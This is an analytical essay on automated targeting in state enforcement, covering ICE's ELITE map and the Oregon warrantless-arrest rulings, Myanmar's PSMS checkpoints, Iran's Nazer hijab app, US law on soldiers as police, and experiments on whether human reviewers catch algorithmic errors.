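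An arrest goal also makes the map's advice harder for an officer to ignore. Without a goal, he can skip a cluster of doubtful pins and spend his day looking for one person whose case he knows well. If he needs eight arrests by evening, doing that makes him likely to fall short. ELITE's output then becomes a pressured output, meaning that he may refuse it but has to find the arrests somewhere else.

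ICE teams face a different kind of pressure from the Spanish police, who accept most of the risk scores they receive. A Spanish officer considers one woman and one score, while an ICE team with a daily goal of eight arrests can arrest people who are not on its target list, because people found near a target also count towards the goal. No published evidence shows that M-J-M-A- was on a target list before officers stopped the van. The plate check pointed to the van's owner, and the officers arrested M-J-M-A- because she was there.

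### The condition for an arrest without a warrant

Immigration arrests are civil, and the usual warrant is an administrative one, issued by an ICE supervisor rather than a judge. An officer may arrest someone without a warrant only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get one. According to Reason (2026), officers judging the risk of escape usually consider whether they know who the person is, whether the person has evaded the authorities before, and whether the person has family or work ties to the community.

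This condition is hard to reconcile with the use of software like ELITE. If a pin is accurate, ICE already knows the person's name and address, which makes it easier to get a warrant and come back. Better information therefore makes it harder to argue that officers had to arrest him on the spot. If the information is poor, officers may not know whether they have found the right person.

The second plaintiff, Victor Cruz Gamez, is a 56-year-old grandfather who has lived in the United States since 1999. Immigration agents pulled him over on 14 October 2025 as he drove home from work. He spent three weeks in detention despite having a driving licence, a valid work permit and a pending visa application. His documents identified him and showed his ties to the area, which counted against any claim that he was likely to disappear. Officers can miss such evidence when they skip the assessment.

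District Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the officers involved in M-J-M-A-'s arrest to testify in person. After two days of evidence in early December, he wrote that he was inclined to grant her petition at least in part. In January 2026 her lawyers, from the nonprofit Innovation Law Lab, asked him to extend the case to everyone in Oregon whom ICE had arrested in the same way.

On about 28 January, the acting director of ICE, Todd Lyons, sent agents a memo on warrantless arrests. According to CBS News' *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon*, Lyons reminded them that they needed a warrant or probable cause to believe that the person was likely to escape. But he also widened the grounds for finding that someone was likely to escape. Government lawyers argued that the memo resolved the problem because agents now had to make and document a finding for every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai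 doubted that it matched what officers were doing in the street.

On 4 February he issued a preliminary injunction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, it barred ICE from making warrantless civil immigration arrests in Oregon without a "pre-arrest individualized determination by the arresting agent" that the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. It also required ICE to report on its warrantless arrests every 30 days. Courts in Colorado and Washington, D.C., had already imposed similar limits, which the government was appealing.

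The words "by the arresting agent" mean that the officer making the arrest must first make the decision himself, about the particular person he is arresting. Neither a supervisor's approval of a list the day before nor a model's output can replace that decision. ICE has a model whose "Hurricane Score" estimates a related risk, that immigrants whom the agency monitors outside detention will fail to comply with their check-ins. Officers may consider the score among other factors when they adjust the monitoring. Under the injunction, an officer in Oregon could not simply adopt such a score as his own finding.

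The judge explained his reasons in a longer opinion on 27 February. He wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farmworkers lived, and that the evidence showed a pattern of arrests without the required assessment. He also warned that the data behind the map could lead agents to people who were lawfully in the country. At this stage he was deciding only that the plaintiffs were likely to win. The injunction left officers free to keep using ELITE, plate checks and Mobile Fortify to choose where to look.

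Kasubhai provisionally certified a class of people arrested since 28 September 2025 without an assessment of their escape risk. Several months later he certified a broader class for warrantless arrests as well, according to Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*. The government has appealed against the injunction and the later certification. Public Citizen, which represents the plaintiffs on appeal, has asked the appeals court to dismiss the challenge to the certification because the government never sought permission to bring it.

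### A false arrest report

By the summer of 2026, Innovation Law Lab believed ICE was ignoring the injunction. Its lawyers claimed officers had made hundreds of warrantless arrests since February, while the government had sent them documents on only 24. The government denied this. In September the judge heard two days of evidence about four men ICE had arrested that year.

OPB's *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (2026) details one of the arrests, as described by an officer identified as J.G. In July he and his partner sat in a Walmart car park in southern Oregon and looked up the plates of nearby cars. One plate led them to a man they believed was in the country illegally. They quickly obtained an administrative warrant for him, followed his car to a lake, and arrested him and his passenger.

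In his report on the passenger, J.G. wrote that he had identified the man by name and established his immigration status before the stop. He admitted on the witness stand that neither statement was true. IBTimes UK's *Federal Judge Rules ICE Agents Are 'Willing to Lie'* adds that he had copied much of the text from his report on the driver. He had not known the passenger was in the car and had no warrant for him at the time. The government's lawyer called it a simple mistake without malice.

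Kasubhai rejected this explanation on 2 November 2026. He found that J.G. had "lied in an official record" to make the arrest look like a lawful arrest under a warrant, and that ICE had violated the injunction by continuing to make warrantless arrests and failing to document them properly. He also drew on the testimony of a man detained in Eugene (Adame, 2026, *Judge cites Eugene detainee's testimony in finding ICE not compliant*).

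Another report placed an arrest in Napa, California, when it had happened in Hood River, Oregon. Another listed a man's Toyota Corolla as a Camry, apparently because the officer had confused the man's car with his brother's. In many reports, officers claimed in nearly identical sentences to be unaware of any community ties. The judge called this "sloppy work," as quoted in KLCC's *‘This is sloppy work’*, and treated it as evidence that officers had not made basic inquiries.

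The government counted 13 warrantless arrests in Oregon between February and August. Kasubhai found that the true number was significantly higher, because many of the warrants ICE relied on were invalid. He did not give a figure, so "hundreds" remains the plaintiffs' estimate.

He also withdrew from the defendants in this case the presumption of regularity, the usual assumption that officials have done their duty properly. ICE must now hand over its administrative warrants and the evidence behind them, even for arrests it classifies as made under a warrant. It must also produce body-camera footage of arrests from 1 September onwards. These records could show whether officers had a warrant before they stopped someone or only obtained one afterwards.

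### The officers' training

Poor training may explain poor police work, and here the training problem came from a different piece of software. ICE was hiring 10,000 new officers and used an AI tool to scan their applications. The tool was meant to identify recruits with law enforcement experience, who needed four weeks of online training instead of eight. The New Republic, citing NBC, reports that it placed most of the recent applicants in the experienced group, including people with no such experience. ICE noticed the error only in mid-autumn of 2025, when most of the hiring was over, and has been correcting it. It is not known how many recruits had already gone out on the streets with half the training.

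An officer who has never learned what makes an arrest lawful is less likely to question a pin or a face match. But the hiring error cannot explain the false report. J.G. was a sworn police officer before he joined ICE and explained to the court what information a warrant requires. J.B. belonged to a unit that specialises in fugitives. Nothing published so far links the misclassified recruits to any of the arrests in the Oregon case.

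### Where the software ends and the officers begin

The Oregon evidence allows a fairly precise division between what the software contributed and what the officers did.

| Step | What the software supplied | What the officers did or failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a place | ELITE's pins and address scores, with leads that an officer called generally inaccurate | Preferred dense areas; the judge found that they targeted towns with many farmworkers |
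| Choosing a vehicle | The registered owner of a number plate | Followed the van in Woodburn without confirming who was driving |
| Identifying a person | Two different candidates for M-J-M-A-'s face | Kept her in custody although the officer was unsure of the match |
| Deciding to arrest without a warrant | Nothing, as far as the evidence shows | Made no individual assessment of the risk of escape |
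| Writing the report | Nothing, as far as the evidence shows | J.G. entered false statements; others repeated stock phrases |

The last two rows show the violations the judge found, which perfect software would not have prevented. Even if every pin had been accurate and Mobile Fortify had named M-J-M-A- correctly, the officers would still have needed to consider whether she was likely to escape. J.G.'s plate check appears to have worked as intended, since it led him to a driver for whom he could get a warrant before the stop. The problems began with the passenger, about whom he had no information from the database.

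This division can understate the software's role in the violations. ELITE and the plate database let officers find many possible targets quickly, but an officer still had to take time to make the legal assessment for each person. A team that aimed for eight arrests a day could save time only on the assessment. On this view, the software contributed to the violations without producing any wrong answers, because it increased the number of people officers met without making the legal assessments any faster.

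ICE could also have found Woodburn without the software. The census shows where Hispanic residents live, and local residents know where farmworkers live. Kasubhai's finding that officers chose such towns because of the people who lived there fits an ordinary sweep almost as well as it fits a raid led by software. The arrest goals would have put pressure on officers in either case. Separating the effect of the software from that of the arrest goals would require ICE's records of which operations began with an area search in ELITE, how many of the people arrested already had a pin, and how often a supervisor rejected a selection.

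## Soldiers and paramilitaries enforcing automated lists at home

The ICE officers in Oregon were civilians with police powers, and a judge could order them to explain an arrest in court. Some governments also use soldiers or militias to enforce the law against their own population. Myanmar's military government runs a monitoring system that flags wanted people at checkpoints, and in 2025 President Trump sent soldiers to accompany immigration officers on raids in Los Angeles. In Iran the police still enforce the law, but vetted volunteers supply many of the names.

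### Why many states separate soldiers from police

Armies train soldiers to defeat an enemy. Police officers learn to question people, preserve evidence and use as little force as they can, and they often work in one district long enough to know it. A police chief may also answer to a mayor or a regional government, while soldiers take orders from a national chain of command. A government that can use its army as a police force therefore needs fewer people outside that chain to cooperate.

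Complaints against soldiers are also harder to pursue than complaints against police. In many countries, military courts try soldiers accused of crimes on duty, and the police complaints body may have no power over the army. Secrecy about the software can add to the difficulty. Sania and colleagues found that centralised AI systems under executive control often escape formal oversight, particularly in security and military institutions.

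Not every country separates the military from the police. France and Italy have gendarmeries, which have military status but do everyday police work. Gendarmes train for that work, so the argument that soldiers lack police training applies less to them than to an infantry battalion.

Soldiers can close a road or clear a square without knowing who anyone is, but to arrest a particular person they need to know who he is, what he is supposed to have done and where he lives. They usually depend on police or informers for this. An automated list provides this information in advance, so a conscript from the other end of the country can read a name on a screen, check it against an identity card and make the arrest.

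A conscript enforcing an automated list is badly placed to notice a mistake. If the screen flags a teacher who has the same name as a wanted man, a local police sergeant may have met them both, but the conscript knows neither and has never learned how to check a match.

Soldiers enforcing an automated list still need police skills, however accurate the list is. A soldier can find a listed person by comparing a card with a screen, but the list doesn't help the soldier decide whether to believe the person's explanation or what to do if the person runs. Armies used paper blacklists long before they had software. The main difference is that a database can hold far more names and a soldier can search it in seconds.

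### Myanmar's monitoring system

Myanmar's army seized power in 2021 and has been fighting resistance groups since. In March 2024 it deployed the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS) across the country, according to the campaign group Human Rights Myanmar. The system runs on computers at checkpoints, hotels and other public places, and the group reports that the system combines digital identity cards with face recognition.

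Accounts of the data behind PSMS vary. BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, from a network of Myanmar news outlets, cites technology experts who believe the system lets the authorities follow phone numbers, bank accounts and people's movements, partly through street cameras. Mizzima (2026), another Myanmar outlet, reports claims by a group called SRD that the system holds personal data on about 50,000 targeted people and combines face recognition and biometric data from the Chinese company Huawei with a Russian application.

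Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* gives a reason to doubt the more impressive descriptions of the system. The magazine could not confirm where the system came from, and its sources said that in practice officials were checking people's details by hand against the digitised national database. BNI's later report, *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*, is compatible with this. It describes officials at bridges and city gates in the south-eastern state identifying travellers by their smart cards or national registration numbers. Such a search needs no face recognition, and a traveller with somebody else's card might get past it. Some checkpoints may have cameras that recognise faces, while at others officials can only type in a traveller's details.

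The best-known arrest figure comes from the military, which claims that 1,657 "fugitives" matched images in the database between 7 March and 21 May 2025 and that police then arrested them, about 22 a day nationwide. Human Rights Myanmar reports this as the military's claim, not its own count. Checking the figure would require knowing who counts as a fugitive, how many alerts officers dismissed, and how many of those arrested were really the people in the database. The military also has a reason to exaggerate, because opponents who believe the system works may stop travelling.

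Even if the number is right, it is weak evidence about soldiers, because the military attributes the arrests to police. An order to local administration offices in Mandalay Region and southern Shan State is better evidence of the army's interest. According to BNI, the order confirmed that officials use PSMS to arrest deserters as well as fugitives and activists.

The evidence on conscription is less direct. Mizzima's *Residents of Taunggyi urged to heighten vigilance* (2026) describes arrests in Taunggyi, the capital of Shan State, by government troops and an allied ethnic armed group, the Pa-O National Organization and its army. Until February 2026, a family whose son appeared on a military service list could often pay a bribe or find a substitute. Since then, the forces have arrested people on the lists immediately, though those who can afford a "ransom" may still escape. The militia of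 Xinjiang's Production and Construction Corps may have similarly arrested people named on a list. It is unclear whether software compiled the Taunggyi lists or whether anyone used PSMS to find the people on them.

The army can also fill its ranks without a list of names, and has little use for one when it needs recruits and doesn't care which ones it gets. In June 2026, a local protest committee in Kalay, in the north-west, said troops were seizing young people and anyone travelling alone, on invented pretexts. BNI's *Myanmar junta escalates forced conscription campaign* calls the arrests arbitrary.

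*State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership*, by ACLED, which collects data on political violence, links a rise in targeted arrests to the military's wider surveillance. Targeted arrests and abductions, including forced recruitment, are most common in the cities of Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay regions. PSMS may be part of the reason, but the military controls these cities tightly and could arrest more people there than in contested areas even without the system.

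The Mon State and Taunggyi reports both involve money. Residents of Mon State complain of extortion as well as arrests at the PSMS checkpoints. An officer who sees an alert knows something that could send a traveller to prison. He has no lawful discretion to let the person go, but if nobody supervises him, he can demand a bribe to ignore the alert.

### Iran's reporting app and cameras

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. To help enforce it, the police offer an app called Nazer, which officers and vetted members of the public use to report women in vehicles who are not wearing a headscarf. Filterwatch (2024), a project that monitors Iran's internet policy, found that the app was not available in public app stores. People get it through the police website or Iranian messaging services, and it works mainly on the country's state-controlled network.

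A user enters the place, the time and the car's number plate. According to a UN report that KEYT quotes, the app then flags the vehicle to the police and texts its registered owner. The text warns of a violation and threatens to have the car impounded if the owner ignores the warnings. Users can also report women in taxis, buses, metro cars and ambulances.

In this process, a person picks out the woman and the software finds the car's owner, who may not have been in it. In *Iran intensifies surveillance on women to enforce hijab law*, a press article reposted by the Alliance of Iranian Women, one driver said she found such a warning unsettling because the recipient cannot tell who made the report and the police never seem to have proof.

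The text message is at most an automated penalty, like a speed-camera fine, except that the evidence is a stranger's claim. Physical force becomes possible when police stop a car to impound it. The officers at the roadside are enforcing an automated decision if the system counts the reports and marks the car for impoundment, but if an officer reads the reports and makes that choice, the software has only passed on a complaint.

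Cameras can replace the volunteer. UN investigators reported that the authorities had installed face recognition at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran to find women without a headscarf, according to The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. The investigators also described drones over public places and believed that cameras on major roads were used in the search. A guard who turned a student away because of a face match would be acting on the software's selection. It is harder to establish what guards at Amirkabir did with the matches.

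The investigators belonged to the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which published these findings in March 2025 after two years of work. The mission accused Iran of systematic human rights violations and crimes against humanity in its repression of dissent, particularly against women and girls. A year earlier, it had found the state responsible for the physical violence that led to the death in custody of 22-year-old Mahsa Amini in 2022. Witnesses said the morality police had badly beaten her during her arrest. The BBC reports that women who defy the veiling laws or protest against them can face arrest, beating and rape in custody.

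These findings about violence cover all enforcement of veiling, much of which needs no app because a patrol can see whether a woman is wearing a headscarf. The Nazer app extends enforcement to places without patrols, and a woman who gets a warning has reason to fear what an arrest could involve. The authorities had said they would suspend a new law with harsher penalties, but women were still reporting more surveillance when the mission published its findings.

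### American law on soldiers as police

The American cases are about who may enforce the law. They do not decide whether the government selected the right people, or whether it may use software to select them.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traces the law's background. American colonists had resented British troops who acted as police in Boston, and James Madison assured critics of the Constitution that the government would not use the militia to execute the laws where civil authorities could do so.

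The Act originated after the Civil War, when federal troops in the South protected the right of former slaves to vote and Southern Democrats wanted the troops gone. Breyer acknowledges that the Act was in many ways a fight over whether Black Americans would be able to vote there. Soldiers can threaten people, but they can also protect them from local authorities, which is one reason for the law to have exceptions.

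The most important exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops against a rebellion, or to enforce federal law when ordinary means fail. When Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025, he relied instead on Section 12406, which lets the president take command of a state's National Guard, the part-time force that normally answers to the governor. Section 12406 applies during an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

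Courts then had to decide whether the president could take control of the Guard and, if so, what its members could do on the street.

| Date | Court | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | District court, California | Control of the Guard | Breyer blocked the order, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court let it stand during the appeal |
| 2 September 2025 | District court, California | What troops may do | Breyer found violations of the Posse Comitatus Act; the Ninth Circuit paused his order |
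| December 2025 | District court, California | Control of the Guard | Breyer rejected two later orders that had extended the deployment |
| 23 December 2025 | Supreme Court, Illinois case | Control of the Guard | The court refused to let the deployment go ahead |
| 23 October 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Control of the Guard | The court ruled against the June 2025 order |

#### What the troops did in Los Angeles

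The force consisted of 4,000 Guard members and about 700 Marines. Their training listed twelve police functions that the Posse Comitatus Act prohibited. The Defense Department's leadership then issued an instruction, at first only orally, allowing four of the twelve: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. The department reasoned that the president's power to protect federal staff and property created an exception.

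An army official coached other agencies on how to ask for troops. The official told them to write "protection" instead of "security" and said the army would have to refuse any request that could not be put in those terms. Soldiers had orders to report violations of the rules on force, but none is known to have done so. The lack of known reports is what one would expect if the soldiers believed what their superiors had told them about the law.

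Troops accompanied ICE on about three-quarters of its operations in and around Los Angeles until mid-July. They mostly held perimeters and blocked roads while civilian agents made the arrests. In Long Beach, soldiers closed a street at six in the morning while agents looked for a man who had thrown rocks at a protest. At a cannabis farm in Mecca, more than 140 miles from central Los Angeles, over 300 troops supported about 200 agents, although there was no specific threat. A Marine guarding a federal building handcuffed a veteran who had twice tried to walk in, and held him for about 25 minutes until federal officers took over.

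Objecting could be uncomfortable even for a general. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops, opposed a plan for a show of force in MacArthur Park on Father's Day, partly because the park would be crowded. A senior Homeland Security official questioned Sherman's loyalty to the country. The operation went ahead in July, with the military vehicles outside the park.

Breyer held that the troops' perimeters, roadblocks and crowd control amounted to executing the laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s LA Troop Deployment Violated Federal Law, Judge Says* reports that his order barred troops from making arrests, searches and seizures and from controlling traffic or crowds, but allowed them to protect federal property. The Daily Journal quotes him as saying he was essentially ordering the government to follow its own "(unedited) training materials". The Ninth Circuit had paused the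 order by December 2025, and its October 2026 ruling concerned only control of the Guard.

#### Trump v. Illinois and the October 2026 ruling

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government took the phrase to mean civilian officers, such as those of ICE. The majority thought it probably meant the regular military. On that reading, the president can call up the National Guard under this part of the statute only where the military may lawfully execute the laws but is unable to do so. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military from executing the laws, and the government had not identified an exception that applied in Illinois.

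The government argued that soldiers who protect federal staff are not "executing the laws" and so would not violate the Posse Comitatus Act. This weakened its case under Section 12406, because it was hard to see how the same protective work could count as executing the laws under that section.

Justice Alito dissented from the preliminary ruling. He found it odd that, as he read the majority opinion, Guard members might be able to arrest immigrants but not protect the officers who normally make those arrests, even though Guard members are better suited to protection. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the outcome on narrower grounds, but warned that the decision could lead presidents to use the regular military more. He also noted that the court had not addressed the Insurrection Act. Just Security reports that scholars think both routes are still open, though the majority's reasoning makes them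 harder to use.

Ten months later the Ninth Circuit applied this reading to Los Angeles. It also rejected, by two votes to one, the claim that the city had been in rebellion, which it defined as a violent, armed and organised uprising against the government as a whole. The dissenting judge thought the court should not have ruled, because the administration wanted to drop its appeal, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*.

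The troops had left Los Angeles by then, but Somin (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* that the ruling still matters because it confirms that courts can review such orders and owe the president only limited deference. A Portland case shows the danger of judges deferring too readily. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that an appeals panel let troops go there partly on the basis of data that the Justice Department later admitted was false.

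#### Did the soldiers act on automated outputs?

In his findings of fact, Breyer does not describe any soldier receiving a list, score or face match. He describes ICE's first targets in Los Angeles as places known for large migrant populations and labour-intensive industries, which anyone could find without software. But the trial was about the soldiers' conduct, not how ICE chose its sites, so his findings are weak evidence that software played no part.

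If ICE had used a map like ELITE to choose a site, the troops who sealed it off with loaded weapons would have been enforcing an automated decision. They would not necessarily have known this, because the agents might have been the only ones to see the map. Since the soldiers were not making the arrests, they would also have been less able than the agents to notice a wrong address.

At the Mexican border, soldiers detain people themselves. The administration has declared six "National Defense Areas" there, and troops had made 161 detentions inside them by August 2026, according to La Opinión's *DOJ amplía el poder militar para detener inmigrantes en la frontera* (2026). That month a Justice Department opinion concluded that soldiers may also arrest trespassers who have just left an area. CBS News' *Justice Department expands military's power to detain migrants accused of trespassing* notes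 that the opinion is advisory and sets no precedent. Soldiers can make these arrests without a list of names because trespass depends on where a person is, though sensors may help soldiers find people.

In an April 2025 memo, the Department of Homeland Security argued that National Guard members who deploy across state lines become federal employees, whom it could then designate as immigration officers. That would bring soldiers much closer to the work ICE did in Woodburn. Joseph Nunn, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects that no court has accepted the provision the memo cites as an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. Scripps News' *DHS memo shows Trump administration explored using National Guard in immigration enforcement* found no public evidence that Guard members had made immigration arrests under that authority.

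## Whether human review corrects the machine

When people object that software is choosing whom the state detains, agencies usually answer that a person makes the final decision. Green collects examples of this answer. The developer of COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use in pretrial and sentencing decisions, encourages staff to override it when their professional judgment differs. Child welfare officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, say that their risk score does not dictate anything because supervisors keep full discretion. People who give this answer assume that someone who is allowed to reject an output will catch its errors.

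Reviewers can correct the machine only if they have time to look at the case and information that did not come from the software, since somebody who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with. They also need the skill to recognise a wrong answer, the authority to refuse, and protection from punishment if they do. Many officers who enforce automated decisions lack at least one of these. Russian border guards can't lift an exit ban, officials in Xinjiang risked detention themselves, and some Spanish police officers have more than 100 women to protect.

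*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too much on a machine's advice, while accountability to others made them rely on it less. *Computer Says No* (2021) suggests this is because people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information. But it matters what they have to account for. Some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override a score. If accepting the score requires neither, an officer can avoid having to justify a decision by agreeing with the score.

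### West Point cadets and an aircraft quiz

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested how future army officers handle a machine's advice. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets came from a compulsory international relations course and volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education, from a 2022 survey of nine countries.

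Each person had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with ten or seven seconds for each. People could see enough to work out the right answer in the five easier rounds, but one of the three features was completely invisible in the harder ones.

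People first gave their own answer. They then received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep their answer or change it. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested for the task or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. This made eight combinations, and in a ninth condition people received no advice.

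Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them (6.5% against 6.1%). Neither how well tested the adviser was nor whether it was an AI made a significant difference to the public.

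| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong, after adjusting for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

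The paper's summary statistics give a second set of switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, with no explanation of why they differ from the first. In both sets, cadets switch at a little over half the public's rate.

The 3.9% and 9.0% also understate how often bad advice misled people who could have checked it. The totals behind them, 516 and 1,592, match the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so following it could not have caused an error. The predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% are a better guide because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. By that measure the cadets still did much better, but bad advice misled them about one time in twelve.

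Kahn and colleagues take the results as some evidence that military education and experience with AI help people use such systems sensibly, but say they cannot prove it. There are at least two other explanations for the gap.

Skill may explain some of the cadets' advantage over the public. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right on a question with two possible answers, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer, and taking advice will sometimes lead them to a wrong one. That isn't clearly automation bias, since they have no better judgment of their own to give up. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets' advantage remained. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

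The other possible explanation is timing. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI tools and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. That may be true of the identification itself, but experience with AI could still affect whether people trust an algorithm. Surveying new members of the public in 2025, or cadets before and after their training, would have separated these explanations better.

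People taking the quiz also had nearly everything a reviewer needs. The picture and the guide were in front of them, and they could refuse the advice without penalty. They also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which, according to Green, can improve how people work with algorithms. An immigration officer who opens ELITE sees a pin and a score before he has formed his own view of who lives at an address. Nobody in the quiz had a superior waiting for eight arrests, and nobody was in danger. The cadets' error rate may therefore be closer to the best officers could achieve than to their error rate on a raid.

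### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer can also fail by overruling a machine that is right. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject algorithmic advice in favour of one's own judgment.

The 44% and 45% in the table probably don't measure what their label suggests. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If cadets had rejected its advice in 229 of those, they would have refused correct advice almost nine times out of ten. The count probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that people discounted right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice is therefore doubtful.

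A case from outside the experiment gives better evidence that aversion can be deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

According to Green, American judges often override a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. That difference is good evidence of bias. It is harder to show that any single override was a mistake, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

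The harm from a wrong rejection depends on the task. If a Spanish police officer lowers a correct rating of extreme risk, a woman may lose protection she needs, but if an immigration officer skips a correct pin, the person will often still be at that address next week. An agency that treats both kinds of error as equally serious will push its raid teams to accept too many pins.

### Police officers and civil servants

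The cadets had not yet served as officers, but Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'*, tested 124 Dutch police officers with street experience in May and June 2021. Each officer read up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to wait for them. Some recommendations matched what experienced officers would expect, such as a spot near the motorway after a cash machine robbery, and others didn't. Half the versions included a short explanation of the recommendation.

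Officers rated their trust in advice that fitted their professional judgment at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Advice that went against their judgment scored 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The effect of the explanations was too small to distinguish from chance. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI recommendations only when these confirm what they already thought. That slightly overstates the results, since even advice that contradicted the officers scored above the middle of the scale. The experiment also had no right answers, so it can't show whether officers catch errors. An officer whose instinct is sound will reject bad advice, but one whose instinct is wrong in the same way as the software, for instance because both associate a neighbourhood with crime, will approve the error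 with more confidence than before.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for this second problem, which they call selective adherence and which means following advice when it matches a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10, and participants read that the score was 95% accurate at predicting performance. Half learned that an algorithm had produced the score, and half that human experts had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation.

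Most participants did not follow the score. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, 11.5% let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from experts. A second experiment with 904 people found much the same. In half the cases in that experiment, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when she had that name, against 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch name. The gap was 6.7 percentage points when the score came from experts and only 1 point when it came from an algorithm, but that contrast could be due to chance. The evidence for the overall effect of the name is also weak, because the effect is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that any bias would run in one direction.

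The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, including some from the police and the defence sector. They followed the algorithm less often than they followed the experts, and they were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to a scandal that had just brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its inputs, to flag claims for childcare benefits as high risk. Employees checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask for more information. Tens of thousands of families nevertheless came under suspicion, often because of their ethnic background, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

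These experiments found "no automation bias" in a narrower sense than usual. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow an equally qualified human. The result would look the same if people followed both too much or both too little. About nine in ten participants overrode a score they had good reason to think was accurate, which could be good judgment or algorithm aversion. The scandal is better evidence of whether review corrects errors, because real officials had the files and could ask questions but still didn't stop the harm.

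### What London officers did with face matches

London's Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers decided whether to act on a match. Researchers watched the final six trials alongside the officers, according to the overview reprinted in *Facial Biometric Failures* (2019). The resulting study is *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019).

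Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that only eight of 42 matches were correct. Green's figure, that officers judged matches correct at three times the true rate, implies that they believed about 24 matches, of which at least 16 were wrong. They must have dismissed the other 18 or so, most of which were presumably incorrect matches. On these rough numbers, human review caught around half of the machine's errors. That is much better than nothing, but it did not protect the innocent people whom officers stopped in the street.

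The police attacked the findings. Thompson writes that the force commissioned the study, while the University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) calls it independently funded. Both could be true if the force invited the researchers and someone else paid them.

The trials are now old, and the force has since reported far fewer false alerts with newer software, but more accurate software doesn't necessarily improve human review. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 50 correct matches in a row has less reason to study the next one closely.

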